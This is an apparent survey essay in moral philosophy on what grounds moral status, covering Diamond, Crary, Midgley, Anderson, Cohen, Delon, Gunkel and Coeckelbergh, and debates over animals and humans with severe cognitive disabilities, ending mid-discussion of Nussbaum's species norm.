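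He also retells a story from Herodotus. King Darius of Persia summoned some Greeks, who burned their dead, and some Callatians, who ate their dead fathers, and each group was horrified by the other's custom. Rachels suggests that the Callatians may have eaten the dead out of respect. If so, both peoples thought dead fathers should be treated specially and disagreed only about how. McMahan concedes that this may vindicate Diamond's core idea but adds that people have often been wrong about *whose* bodies deserve respect. Many societies thought they had no more reason to respect the corpses of another tribe than those of animals. Even now, people in his own society hold funerals for premature newborns but discard the bodies of late-term fetuses that may be more developed.

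McMahan's best argument is that even if the concept of a human being contains a moral view, as Diamond claims, the concept came from earlier generations, who could have been mistaken, and people can form new concepts that express better views. This argument does not depend on whether cannibalism is thinkable. Diamond answers that an appeal to prevent suffering undermines itself if it tries to erase the distinction between human beings and animals, because people do not have obligations as members of one animal species among others. A defender of capacities can reply, with Korsgaard, that people have obligations because they can reflect on reasons and act on them. That explains who has duties without using Diamond's richer concept of a human being. McMahan therefore shows that describing the concept is not enough to justify it, though he does not show that Diamond has misdescribed it.

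Gaita is more open about the lack of a justification. He thinks every human being is irreplaceable in a way no animal is, and he calls the individuality behind this "groundless, formed from our attachments". McMahan asks whether anything people love enough would become irreplaceable. If so, Gaita's view gives no reason to favor a stranger over a much-loved dog.

*Eating Meat and Reading Diamond* (2008) defends Diamond, using her argument against the "anti-humanist thesis", the widespread view that being human plays no important role in moral thinking.

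### Crary on seeing animals clearly

Crary tries to supply an argument that Diamond's critics find missing, that the moral significance of human beings and animals is real and can be perceived. Moral individualists, as Crary describes them, think that recognising something as an animal gives us no guidance on how to treat it until we have examined its capacities. In her 2010 critique, she uses the philosophy of mind to argue against this view.

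Crary asks her readers to imagine that someone in the next office is sitting quietly with a book, breathing regularly and making no effort to hide anything, yet is in excruciating pain. She thinks this makes no sense, because a sensation that gave a person no urge to wince, cry out or protect part of her body would not be awful, and nobody could recognise it as pain. People do hide their pain, but then they are holding back an urge to express it. Crary thinks it also makes no sense to suppose that a dog is in excruciating pain while it lies at someone's feet, gazing calmly at nothing in particular.

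Pain is therefore tied to its expression, and Crary thinks people learn to recognise that expression as calling for a response. Children learn what pain is partly because adults respond to their cries, and partly because adults shape how the children respond to the cries of others. When they see a movement as a wince, they already see it as calling for certain responses, such as concern, rather than seeing a neutral pattern of movements and discovering later that it matters.

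To see a creature's pain, then, one needs some sense of what matters in its life. Crary calls this an ethical orientation, and argues that people need it before they can see an animal's mind at all. Moral individualists reverse this order, finding out about an animal's mind first and then deciding whether it matters. Singer, for example, holds that we infer an animal's pain from its behaviour and physiology, never with complete certainty. Crary thinks that people sometimes simply see it, as when a dog hit by a car shakes and whimpers.

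Veterinary practice gives her view some support. A rabbit in pain often just sits still, and an experienced veterinarian may see that it needs help when a new student sees only a quiet animal.

An obvious objection is that people project their values onto animals and only think they see them there. Crary replies that this assumes an accurate view of the world must leave out every subjective response. She argues that nobody has a clear idea of what such a view would be, since even ordinary perception supports beliefs only by drawing on concepts. People do sometimes project their values, but that has to be shown case by case. She develops this position in *Inside Ethics* (2016). According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Avner Baz broadly agrees with her but doubts that it is helpful, or even truthful, to locate "moral characteristics" in the objective world.

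Even if Crary is right about objectivity, her argument has a weak point. She uses "ethical" broadly, to cover any sense of what matters in a life. A torturer has this sense, because he has to know how much pain matters to his victim. Crary accepts that someone can see a creature's mind correctly and still treat it badly, and she could add that the torturer understands what response pain calls for and deliberately withholds it. But a farmer who notices that a hen is lame and simply records it as a cost may see the hen's pain without seeing it as a reason to do anything. Crary has to say that he is missing something about the hen, but her critics can reply that he sees the hen well enough and does not care.

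Crary makes a stronger claim about animals that lack the usual capacities. She argues that someone who feels no pity for a dog with severe brain damage fails to see that it has suffered a loss. In her view, someone who cannot understand why a driver would steer around a dead animal on the road is also missing something. She concludes that animals merit respect as the kinds of creatures they are, whatever their individual capacities, and she says the same of human beings with severe disabilities. A review of *Inside Ethics* in La Vie des idées (2017) quotes a similar claim from the book, that simply being an animal of a certain kind is morally important.

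Crary's use of the word "kind" makes capacities relevant again. Monsó and Grimm quote her remark that the sort of respect an animal merits depends on whether its kind characteristically has psychological qualities or is too primitive to have them. On this view, a brain-damaged dog merits pity partly because dogs normally have rich mental lives, while a sponge merits none. This brings Crary close to Cohen and Scanlon, who also look to what is normal for a kind, and like them she must explain why the abilities of other dogs should affect what people owe to this one. She would answer that the loss is real and that anyone who looks at the dog with the right sensitivity can see it.

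### The chimpanzee who pulls a face

Monsó and Grimm think that Crary's critique does not apply to moral individualism itself. Being human, being a patient with dementia and being a body that was once a person are all characteristics of an individual, so a moral individualist in Rachels's broad sense can count any of them as relevant. They argue that moral individualists should also count some group memberships. For example, a football coach who lets only his own players onto the training pitch wrongs nobody, however well the others play.

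They attribute the problem to a narrower theory of value, which recognises only harms that an individual experiences or that frustrate its preferences. Someone who holds this theory can't explain how one could wrong the dead, but an individualist who believes in other kinds of harm can. This correction is useful, but it saves individualism by making it very undemanding. If every true description of an individual counts as one of its characteristics, almost every moral theory is individualist.

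Crary's later view supports this. In a 2018 chapter, she no longer rejected all forms of moral individualism. She called the views of Singer and similar philosophers "traditional" moral individualism and defended an "alternative" kind, which also requires attention to the individual animal but allows that factors besides its capacities may matter.

Crary uses Gruen's example of a chimpanzee who grew up in the entertainment industry. His trainers taught him to pull a ridiculous face whenever he was with humans. He now lives safely in a sanctuary, but he still pulls the face at every human he meets, unaware that he is making a spectacle of himself. As Monsó and Grimm report, Crary argues that the training harmed him in a way that utilitarians cannot capture, because he cannot register the harm. To see the harm, one has to know his particular history and that he is a chimpanzee, an animal that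 people would find majestic and frightening in the wild.

Gruen regards the face as an affront to his dignity, and she applies the same idea to captivity. In *Upholding the Dignity of the Chimpanzee* (The Wesleyan Argus, 2010), she argues that controlling what captive chimpanzees eat and whom they spend time with may violate their dignity even if they do not suffer. A capacity-based account can explain much of this case, because chimpanzees can make choices and their keepers prevent them from doing so.

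The face is harder to explain in this way. The training may well have been cruel, but it is over, and pulling the face now seems to do him no harm. If a nerve injury had given a wild chimpanzee the same grimace, few people would call it an indignity. The trained grimace seems to be an indignity because people designed it to make him laughable, and only creatures with a practice of mocking one another could do that. The case therefore supports Diamond's idea that people can recognize some wrongs to animals only by using concepts they first apply to themselves.

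It is less clear whether the chimpanzee has suffered a *harm*. One could say that his trainers showed contempt for him, which is a fault in them and leaves him no worse off. Judgements about dignity are also hard to check. Gruen, writing for the National Humanities Center (2011), asks whether rhinestone leashes are an indignity to dogs, and says it is as hard to decide what counts as an indignity for other animals as it is for humans. People who dislike rhinestones may just think the dog looks silly. Crary needs a way to distinguish the chimpanzee's case from this one, and his history of exploitation is probably the best candidate.

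### Rationalism, naturalism and reductionism

Monsó and Grimm find a more lasting contribution in three faults that Diamond and Crary identify in capacity-based theories.

Rationalism is the attempt to keep emotion out of the argument. Singer says in *Animal Liberation* that he is not especially fond of animals, and that reason, not emotion, requires people to apply their basic moral principles to animals. Diamond thinks this ignores pity, which helps people grasp what suffering and death are. Monsó and Grimm admit that she offers little argument for this, and they turn to psychology for support. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work indicates that people need emotions to act on their moral judgements. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that moral development depends on emotion, citing as evidence psychopaths, who have severe emotional deficits and lack guilt and remorse.

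These findings give animal advocates a good reason to appeal to people's feelings, but they don't show that feelings justify anything. Many people pity rabbits more than rats, although a rat in a trap may suffer just as much. Singer can say that people need principles because their pity is uneven in this way. The charge of rationalism is fair only if he thinks that someone without feeling for others could fully understand what is bad about suffering, and his argument doesn't depend on that view.

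The charge of naturalism has two parts. One is that Singer and others try to reason about animals from no particular point of view, as if they were not human. Diamond and Crary think that nobody can do this and that nobody should want to, since it would mean giving up the imagination and sympathy through which people understand animals. The other is that capacity-based theories try to derive duties from biological facts about individuals, when such facts guide action only in the light of shared practices. (Crary calls her own position naturalist in a wider sense, because she thinks that the natural world itself contains moral features.)

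Monsó and Grimm support the second part with an example. Someone says that it is fine to kill cows painlessly because cows have no concept of death, and a critic answers that human babies have no concept of death either. This answer works only because people already cherish babies and would never eat them, so the force of the argument from species overlap depends on a practice. The observation is correct, and philosophers who use that argument seldom mention it. But a defender of capacities can treat the conviction about babies as evidence without holding that the practice behind it makes it true.

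Practices cannot replace facts about the animals, either. Diamond once thought that friendship was possible with titmice but not with hippopotamuses. Films of whales with their Greenpeace rescuers then made her suspect that her view was too narrow. The rescuers' practice could have this effect only because whales, unlike cactuses, are animals one might befriend. With an unfamiliar animal such as an octopus, people may have no useful practice to draw on and have to start with its biology.

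Reductionism, the last of the charges, is the attempt to derive all of morality from as few principles as possible. Utilitarianism is the clearest case, since it needs little more than the claim that pleasure is good and pain is bad, and a rule for adding them up. Monsó and Grimm object that someone may have different reasons for treating a baby, a neighbour, a grandmother and a dead body with care. A theory that recognises only one reason will miss the others. They think an approach that accepts all these reasons could explain more of what people believe.

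This objection is strong against utilitarianism but much weaker against McMahan, who recognises special relations as well as capacities and has two different accounts of why killing is wrong. A theory can also accommodate a belief without explaining it. A list with a separate reason for every conviction would fit everything people now believe, but the veterinarian could not use it to decide what to do when her duty to a patient conflicts with its owner's wishes.

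Monsó and Grimm accept that she would need theory for this. They compare moral principles to a walking stick, which helps people walk better but can't make them walk. They think she notices the conflict because she already understands what it is to have a patient, and principles then help her think it through.

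## The case for grounding moral status in community and relations

Diamond and Crary are mainly interested in how people come to see an animal as a pet, a patient or a fellow creature. Other philosophers think the bond itself is what matters, whatever concepts people bring to it. Suppose a hermit who has never heard of pets takes in an injured rabbit and feeds it for years, until it could no longer survive outdoors. Many defenders of relational accounts would say he owes the rabbit food anyway, because he made it dependent on him.

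Modest versions of this view hold that people have duties toward any animal that can suffer, and that bonds with animals add further duties. Clare Palmer, Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have developed theories of this kind. Bolder versions hold that relations help determine whether an animal counts morally, or how much.

### The mixed community

Mary Midgley argued in *Animals and Why They Matter* (1983) that human communities have always included animals. McElwain explains in *The Mixed Community* (2016) that she thought people could tame animals only because the animals were social too, and so could bond with particular people, read their signals and learn to obey them. She compared the barrier between species to a wire fence that looks imposing higher up but is full of holes near the ground. Adults on official business can't get past it, but children and young animals go through all the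 time, so hardly anyone grows up thinking of the social world as purely human.

Midgley used this history against behaviourists, who held that animals' feelings are hidden from us and may not exist. People have worked successfully with animals for thousands of years by recognising their moods. Even cruelty to animals depends on recognising that they have feelings, since there is "very little comfort in working off ill-temper on a cushion". Human language also developed among people who lived with animals. Midgley concluded that words for moods applied to animals from the start, so someone who calls a dog frightened need not be extending a word that first applied only to humans.

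This makes it harder to excuse indifference by pleading ignorance, but it doesn't yet show that people owe animals anything. A mule driver has to know when his mule is tired or afraid to get the most work out of it, and Midgley herself said that exploitation requires sympathy. A community can therefore include animals and still treat them brutally.

Midgley also keeps a role for capacities. She distinguishes social claims, which people respond to on behalf of sentient members of their communities, from ecological claims on behalf of things like forests and species. A rose bush by the veterinarian's door is closer to her family than the garden rabbit is, but it has no social claim on her, presumably because it feels nothing.

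Membership matters more to Midgley's account of priorities. She thinks closeness is morally important but not supreme, and she rejects the picture of concentric circles in which the claims of those closest to us always take priority. For example, the veterinarian may save the best carrots for her daughter's rabbit, but she shouldn't leave a wild rabbit bleeding on the lawn so that the pet can eat on time. Midgley offers no formula for harder conflicts and thinks any simple formula would be deceptive.

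### Anderson's cases

Elizabeth Anderson makes a bolder claim in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (2005). She agrees that animals have rights but denies that anyone can infer those rights from their capacities, as she thinks the argument from species overlap tries to do. She looks for cases in which equal capacities do not bring equal rights.

Suppose parrots can learn as much language as a toddler, and some humans can never learn more than that. Those humans have a right to language lessons, but it would be absurd to say that parrots do. Singer can explain the difference by appealing to interests, since a human needs language to live among other humans and a parrot lives well without it. Anderson accepts this explanation for the language case, but thinks interests of this kind cannot explain her other cases.

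Anderson describes a woman with Alzheimer's disease so advanced that she recognises neither other people nor herself. Leaving her unwashed, with her hair uncombed or in dirty clothes, is still an indignity to her, and only partly because of her health. If her relatives found her naked and eating from a bowl like a dog, they might well say that the staff were treating her like an animal. Yet dressing a dog and feeding it with a spoon would make a mockery of the dog. Dogs have a dignity of their own, which spraying graffiti on their fur would violate. Anderson concludes that dignity, for humans and animals alike, is whatever makes a body decent for human society, given how people relate to beings of that kind.

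A defender of capacities could reply that the woman once had wishes about how she would live at the end of her life, and that these still bind the people who care for her. This reply doesn't extend to the dog, which never had a wish about graffiti. But Anderson also claims that the relatives' shock makes sense only if humans rank above animals. This doesn't follow from her example, because a nurse can think that a bowl on the floor suits a dog and not a woman without ranking dogs lower.

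Anderson's next case concerns food. Toddlers have a right to it, and dolphins are probably at least as capable as toddlers. Feeding wild dolphins would normally harm them, because they would lose the skills they use to feed themselves, but suppose their prey has vanished and a pod is about to starve. Anderson thinks that people might feed the dolphins out of sympathy or to protect the ocean's ecosystem, but that no dolphin has a right to the food.

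Anderson says the same about protection from predators. Regan had argued that people need not defend wild prey because predators do no moral wrong. She points out that a lion does no wrong in attacking a child either, yet people must still protect the child. In her view the difference is that the child was born into human society, which undertakes to provide for its members. Everyone can respect a right against attack by holding back, but a right to food requires particular people to supply it, and Anderson thinks only membership in a society can determine who they are. Pets and zoo animals have a right to food because their keepers have brought them into human society and left them no other way to live.

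This is persuasive about pets, but less so about the dolphins. A government could make its coastguard responsible for feeding starving dolphins. If nobody has that job now, perhaps people ought to create it, so the lack of an arrangement does not show that the dolphins have no claim to one.

### Animals that cannot live at peace with people

Anderson considers the mice and rats that live in people's houses. They are subjects of a life in Regan's sense, so on his theory exterminating them seems to violate their rights. But they cannot change their behaviour to accommodate human interests, and nobody can negotiate with them. Anderson describes this as a permanent state of war in which respecting their rights would amount to surrender. On her view, people may therefore kill them or drive them out, even by methods that cause great suffering if there is no other way. She concludes more generally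 that how much creatures count morally "depends, deeply, on the kind of relations they can have with us."

She doesn't think people win this conflict simply because their interests are greater. Household rodents rarely threaten anyone's life except during a plague, and an impartial judge would hardly consider a dirty bedroom worse than a painful death. That description is fair, but it also gives the rat's defender an argument. If so little is at stake for people, perhaps they should tolerate more mess or pay for a quicker poison.

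Whether peace is possible also depends partly on what people do. Anderson allows that people and animals can be at peace by living apart, so a gardener who can keep rabbits out with a fence is not at war with them. The veterinarian would then have no excuse for setting a trap, even though people call the rabbit a pest. Better building methods might similarly keep mice out. Anderson accepts that such conditions change over time. She says that hunter-gatherers could not grant animals substantial rights because they could not have survived without hunting.

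Two features of Anderson's account bring capacities back in. First, she says that nobody may torture even vermin for fun, whether or not people could live at peace with them. The obvious explanation is that rats can suffer. The second feature is her treatment of humans who cannot accommodate anyone else's interests. A man with severe dementia might attack whoever comes near him, and no one can reason with him. People may restrain him, but nobody thinks they may poison him. Anderson's answer is that humans are by nature fit to live with one another, whereas animals can't discard their own nature. Since the man himself is no longer fit to live with others, this answer appeals to what is normal for his species.

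### Using community to keep animals out

Carl Cohen also appeals to community and species, but he does so to defend animal experiments. In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, Cohen (1986) argues that rights are claims that arise only within a community of moral agents. To hold a right, one must be able to understand rules of duty that apply to everyone, including oneself, and to see that what is just may conflict with what one wants. He concludes that animals have no rights because they cannot do this, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a baby zebra has a right not to be eaten.

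Cohen still thinks people owe humane treatment to all sentient creatures. He says that his dog has no right to daily exercise or veterinary care, but that he has an obligation to provide them. Animals therefore seem to have moral status on Warren's definition, though a much weaker kind than humans have. Cohen also thinks medical researchers should use more animals, to spare human subjects.

To account for humans who, like animals, cannot make moral claims, Cohen appeals to their kind, as Finnis and Scanlon do. He thinks nobody should test people for moral judgement one at a time, and he adds that humans who become disabled retain something that animals never had. But someone with a severe cognitive disability from birth never had the ability to make moral judgements, so in this respect she shares only her kind with other humans.

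Midgley's community is made up of beings that live together and respond to one another's moods, while Cohen's is made up of beings that can hold one another to rules. Which community matters depends on what membership is supposed to explain. Like rationality in Korsgaard's argument, membership in Cohen's community explains who has duties but not who is owed them, because people can wrong infants even though infants can't follow rules. Once Cohen allows membership to come from something other than a being's own ability to make claims, he has to explain why being born to human parents confers it and spending a lifetime in a human household does not.

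History gives some reason to prefer the more inclusive community. *Animal Passions*, a review of Midgley's book in Philosophy Now, recalls the Chartists, who campaigned in nineteenth-century Britain for every man to have the vote and either forgot about women or found reasons to leave them out. The reviewer thinks it is now time to include animals among those to whom people have obligations. But the Chartists' mistake doesn't show how far to extend the community, and nobody thinks they were also wrong to leave out dogs. Critics could say that women were as able to vote as men and needed the vote as much. They could also say that women already worked in the society and obeyed its laws. Only the second argument is relational, and it gives some support for including sheepdogs, which also work and obey, but none for including wild rabbits.

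### Animals as participants

Cohen assumes that no animal can belong to a community of moral agents, but Behdadi disputes this in *A Practice-Focused Case for Animal Moral Agency*. Philosophers usually say that a moral agent must be able to reflect on its reasons. Behdadi instead follows a tradition that began with P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment*, and argues that a moral agent is anyone who takes part in a practice of holding one another responsible. Participants expect certain behaviour of one another, react when someone falls short, and respond to such reactions with excuses or apologies.

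Dogs, wolves and coyotes seem to do something similar when they play. A dog invites another to play with a "play bow", crouching on its forelegs with its hindquarters in the air. Stronger dogs hold back their bites and roll over to let weaker ones win. If one dog bites too hard, the other may stop and cock its head, and the offender often bows again, as if to say that it was only playing. Dogs avoid or chase off those that repeatedly cheat, for instance by bowing and then attacking, but they are lenient with puppies, much as people are with small children.

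Behdadi argues that dogs have probably internalised the rules of play, rather than keeping them only to avoid being chased away, because play rarely turns into fighting even when one dog is much bigger and has little to fear. A simpler explanation is that a big dog that enjoys playing avoids hurting its partner because that would end the game. Behdadi also argues that human and canine practices have the same function, keeping peace in a group whose members depend on one another, and that similar dispositions make both possible. The shared function is plausible, but animals can solve the same problem by different means, so it is weak evidence that dogs share the human disposition to follow norms for their own sake.

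Behdadi's argument is about moral agency and does not provide a test of moral status. On Behdadi's account, young children are exempt from full responsibility, but they still matter morally. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports counting dogs and perhaps some other social animals as members of the moral community, but gives little reason to count hens. It does weaken Cohen's claim that animals cannot be members, although Cohen would answer that a dog that bows after a hard bite has not judged its action by a general rule.

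The dogs in these studies mostly play with one another, whereas Anderson is interested in practices that dogs share with people. She draws on Vicki Hearne, an animal trainer and writer, who describes how a dog called Salty earned the freedom of the house by learning to respect other people's privacy and food dishes. Hearne thinks people earn this freedom in the same way. The trainer takes on obligations too, including a duty to correct the dog fairly so that it can learn. This is a good model of how a relationship can create particular rights. But an untrained dog can suffer just as much, so the model would do poorly at explaining how an animal comes to matter.

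### Relational personhood

Delon (2023) does not require animals to take part as agents. In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, he asks whether his cat is a person and answers that she is if he owes anything directly to her. He distinguishes duties that exist for an animal's sake from the narrower class of "directed" duties. Someone who breaks a directed duty to a cat does wrong and also wrongs the cat, and others may blame him on her behalf. Delon calls any being owed such duties a person, which is a much broader use of the word than the usual philosophical one, which requires self-awareness or reason.

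Delon borrows part of his account from the philosopher Marya Schechtman, who defines persons by the kind of life they lead. Persons live in what she calls "person-space", where others name them, bring them up, make friends with them and mourn them. Schechtman counts a child who will never talk or dress herself as a person, because her family brings her into that kind of life. She does not extend this to dogs, because she thinks a dog is a different kind of being and not a human who developed unusually. Delon thinks this merely assumes that the usual line between humans and animals is justified. He asks why being brought into that kind of life is enough for the child but not for a dog.

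One danger is that a society could then deny personhood to anyone it chose to leave out. Delon answers that slaves were persons whether or not slaveholders recognised them. On his view, a being's status depends on the properties and relations that determine which goods it can have and benefit from. A pig, a hen or a cat can flourish only with a place in human society, and so has a claim to one even if people now deny it. The same is true of a chimpanzee that grew up among humans and now needs a sanctuary, but not of one that has always lived in the forest. Delon also includes many animals that live alongside people, such as pigeons and raccoons, and thinks whales and elephants may have a person-space of their own.

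This protects Delon from the charge that he makes status depend on popularity, but his account then relies mostly on flourishing. One might object that the pig's need for human society is a fact about the pig, just as a pianist's skill is a fact about the pianist even though she owes it to a teacher. Delon replies that what is good for the pig depends on its nature and its surroundings together. He is right, but a defender of capacities can still say that the pig's nature explains why its surroundings matter, since a pig can flourish and, unlike a cactus garden, can be lonely.

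Wild animals pose a more serious problem. Delon says that many of them are not persons, though they still have a basic moral status and their suffering can outweigh the claims of persons. But if someone tortures a wild rabbit, he seems to wrong it, and on Delon's definition that would make the rabbit a person. Delon allows that people acquire directed duties to wild animals when they make the animals dependent or vulnerable, for example by destroying their habitat. One could add that a torturer makes his victim vulnerable. But then anyone who harms a sentient animal enters the relevant relation with it, and the relation no longer distinguishes animals that are persons from those that are not.

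The word "person" may be part of the problem. *Persons and the moral community*, by Women in Parenthesis, builds on Midgley and rejects the division between persons and nonpersons because it creates dangerous exclusions. Delon hopes to avoid these exclusions by widening the category of persons, but some animals that can suffer seem likely to fall outside it wherever he draws the boundary.

### How an animal comes to count

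Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel ask under what conditions a being becomes a moral subject, instead of what properties it has. Philosophers usually choose a property that confers moral status, then check whether a being has it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, object that people can be uncertain both about which property confers moral status and about whether a being has it. They also think that in real life people first respond to an animal as someone who matters, and afterwards find the properties that seem to justify their response.

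Gunkel and Coeckelbergh start from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins when another person faces us and calls for a response, before we know what that person is like. They think an animal can face us too, though Levinas had human beings in mind. Whether an animal does so depends partly on language, technology and social relations. Industrial farming, for instance, defines animals as raw material, and its methods keep people from meeting them as individuals. This helps explain how someone can love a dog and never think about pigs. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh apply the same approach to robots, and think a robot's standing should depend on the roles it plays in human society.

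Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, objects that this leaves moral standing to human perception. What happens inside the other being seems irrelevant, so the relation runs in only one direction. Sætra contrasts this with relational theories in animal ethics, which he says require some mutuality. People also become attached to things that have no inner life, such as a child's security blanket or the castaway's volleyball in the film *Cast Away*. If attachment is enough, it is unclear why the volleyball should not have moral standing.

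Sætra also presents a dilemma, using Paro, a robot seal that people can stroke and talk to. If moral standing comes from actual relationships, a person who bonds with one Paro has duties to that one and none to an identical Paro in a box. If it comes from the potential to form relationships, every Paro has standing, but then standing depends on a property they all share. The same dilemma applies to rabbits, since a rabbit that nobody has met either has no standing or has it because of its own properties.

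Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to do without properties. In their view, properties matter as they appear to people within a relationship, and nobody has access to what a being is in itself. They quote the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who grants that people probably don't establish the facts about a being before working out how they should treat it. Nyholm still thinks that its mental properties help determine what treatment is appropriate. His position seems right. A veterinarian may care about a rabbit before she knows that its leg is broken, but the break hurts the rabbit before she finds out. Any uncertainty about how much it hurts gives her reason to be careful, but not to think that the pain depends on her response.

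Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also reject the charge of relativism. Coeckelbergh argues that moral status becomes a social fact once a community has established it in words and actions, and that no individual can change it at will, so it is not true that anything goes. But this stability does not help hens in a society that agrees to treat them as egg machines. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to criticise such exclusions, and they can show how words and cages keep people from noticing the hens. To say that people are making a mistake, however, they need something about the hens that people have failed to notice, and the most plausible candidate is that the hens are suffering.

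## Humans with severe cognitive disabilities as a test

Suppose a woman was born with a cognitive disability so severe that she will never talk, make plans or understand a promise. Most people think that killing her would be murder, and that others owe her more help than usual because she depends on it. But accounts on which people matter more than rabbits because of their higher capacities seem to imply that her claims are weaker than other people's, and perhaps no stronger than those of an animal with a similar mind.

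Crary and defenders of the argument from species overlap both take it as certain that nobody may sacrifice this woman. The defenders conclude that people should treat animals better, while Crary concludes that the theories behind the argument are false.

McMahan divides the difficulty into two problems. The "separation problem" is to find a morally significant intrinsic difference between all humans and all other animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all humans can be moral equals when the psychological capacities of some are no higher than those of certain animals. Singer can say that the woman's interests count as much as anyone's, but on his view so do a rabbit's, which few people will accept. According to *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, most people would let surgeons kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Nobody suggests doing this to a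 human with similar capacities, even to save several lives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports that some critics find such comparisons unnecessary and offensive. McMahan admits that the comparisons can be painful for families and that raising the question could lead to worse treatment for people who have often suffered neglect and cruelty. He thinks the comparison should mainly change how people treat animals, and that, to be consistent, campaigners for the rights of people with severe cognitive disabilities should become vegetarians.

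The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay doubts that the comparisons make sense. McMahan replies in *Radical Cognitive Limitation* that human brains develop gradually. A conscious fetus at seven months has less capacity for reasoning or social life than an adult chimpanzee, and an injury or a genetic condition could stop its development there. His argument concerns only people whose capacities and potential have been this limited from the start, so it leaves out people with dementia or milder disabilities. It may also leave out some people with severe disabilities who, as Kittay points out, clearly appreciate music, but even a small remaining group is enough to raise the problem.

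### Special care

Crary objects that capacity-based accounts treat a severe cognitive disability as a reason for less consideration, whereas most people believe it calls for "special solicitude". She concludes that defenders of these accounts cannot explain why it is particularly vile to take advantage of someone with advanced Alzheimer's disease. She also borrows Diamond's example of parents who find their child ridiculing a disabled person and are more outraged because that person cannot understand the insult.

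A defender of the capacity-based account can explain some of this. The strength of a reason to help someone is poor evidence of her moral status, since a woman who cannot feed herself needs more help than one who can. She is also easier to exploit, because she cannot complain or call the police. But a rabbit in a hutch is just as helpless, and hardly anyone thinks it has an equal claim to care. Need and vulnerability therefore explain why people owe the woman more help than they owe other humans, but not why they owe her more than they owe a rabbit. It is even harder for the defender to explain what is wrong with the ridicule, since the person it targets feels no pain and is not deprived of anything he needs.

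Singer answers this kind of criticism by refusing to rely on ordinary moral judgements, because he thinks doing so would only protect what people already believe. He wants a self-evident principle to regulate them. Crary replies that Singer is assuming ordinary judgements cannot be objectively correct by themselves, and that they should count against his theory unless there is a specific reason to distrust them. Singer can still use the argument from species overlap to show other people that their beliefs are inconsistent, but he can't also use their certainty about disabled humans as evidence for his own view.

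Crary's own explanation is that the woman has suffered a great deprivation, and that people who see her as a less fortunate fellow human see something real. McMahan doubts that it is a deprivation. A physical disability may keep someone from a level of well-being they could otherwise reach, but this woman's limits belong to her individual nature, just as a dog's inability to enjoy novels belongs to the dog's nature and is not thought to be a misfortune for it.

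Many disabled people also reject the idea that disability is a misfortune, except where society makes it one. They can insist on equal status without accepting that their lives are tragic, so an argument for equality would be better if it didn't depend on pity.

### "Some mother's child"

In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay appeals to the saying that everyone is "some mother's child". Everyone has this relation to someone, however their mind develops, since every human has a mother and none survives infancy without care. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status.

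The encyclopedia's main objection to accounts of this kind is that a relationship gives reasons only to those within it, which would leave out McMahan's Martians. Kittay could reply that her claim also applies to people outside the relationship. A stranger who meets the woman can recognise that she is somebody's daughter, just as he can recognise that she is in pain, and on Kittay's view this gives him a reason too. That reply is coherent, but Kittay would still have to explain why being a daughter matters for the woman's own sake and not only for her mother's.

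It is also unclear whether moral status is supposed to come from being born to a mother or from being cared for. If birth is enough, a calf qualifies, because it has a mother too. If care is required, an infant whom everyone has abandoned seems to lose her claim when she needs it most. *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies* considers infants who lack family support and infants with severe cognitive disabilities. It argues that neither Kittay's theory nor McMahan's adequately supports its intended conclusions about such infants, and that both theories ultimately rely on deep convictions about who belongs among moral equals.

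Kittay does not mean to raise the standing of animals, and she denies that keeping a pet is morally like being a parent. But her point about pets does not cover the calf, whose own mother may lick it clean and call for it after a farmer takes it away. To exclude the calf, Kittay has to say what is special about human parenthood. She appeals partly to a human "form of life", in which people share hopes, fears, activities and ways of knowing one another. Stephen Mulhall likewise says that people see one another as fellow creatures who share a life with language and culture.

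McMahan answers that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities do not share language, culture or ways of knowing, and that if some simpler kind of participation is enough, many animals participate more than these people do. He quotes the philosopher George Pitcher, who described his dogs, Lupa and Remus, as surrogate children. All Pitcher's friends knew the dogs, and his friend the novelist Joyce Carol Oates put them in a book. A guide dog takes part in human society in a more practical way, by leading its owner safely through a city.

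Mulhall also suggests that disabled people are fellow creatures because only a misfortune that could have befallen any human keeps them out of the common life. McMahan objects that if people can be fellow creatures without sharing in the common life, then sharing in it is not what makes them fellow creatures. Mulhall's suggestion also has the ugly implication that someone who could never have inherited sickle-cell anaemia has a weaker reason to help people who have it.

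McMahan's argument shows that participation in a shared life can't be a standard that includes every human and excludes every animal. A philosopher who lowers the standard for participation to include more humans must also give pets and guide dogs a higher moral status, but has little reason to do the same for hens. That philosopher still needs another reason to protect a human who doesn't respond to anyone.

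### The norm for a species

Under the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, justice requires giving individuals the chance to do and be certain things. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she judges what an individual needs to flourish by the way of life characteristic of its species. Language is central to human life, so a disabled child who struggles to speak should get help with speaking or signing, whereas a dog does not need language to flourish.

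Cohen and Scanlon appeal to an individual's kind to settle whether it has full moral status. Nussbaum uses the species norm mainly to settle what counts as doing well, and so what help is due. Her approach therefore explains quite directly why people with severe cognitive disabilities are owed special care, since they may need a great deal of help to come close to a flourishing human life. Monsó and Grimm count Nussbaum as an individualist because, on her approach, we need to know what sort of being an individual is to know what would harm it.

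Nussbaum's approach also raises the standing of animals. A hen in a cage too small for her to spread her wings cannot live as hens characteristically do, and Nussbaum considers this a matter of justice as well as kindness. The norm alone does not establish whether the hen's claim is weaker than a human's or equally strong.

McMahan argues against the general idea that a species norm determines how well off someone is. He says high cognitive capacities are only statistically part of human nature, since some humans lack them. The statistics also change. If most humans in the history of the species had minds more like those of chimpanzees, people today might be further from the norm than the woman is. The encyclopedia describes a version of his Superchimp example in which the enhanced chimpanzees come to outnumber ordinary ones. On theories that base status on what is normal for a species, ordinary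 chimpanzees would then rise in status even though they had not changed.

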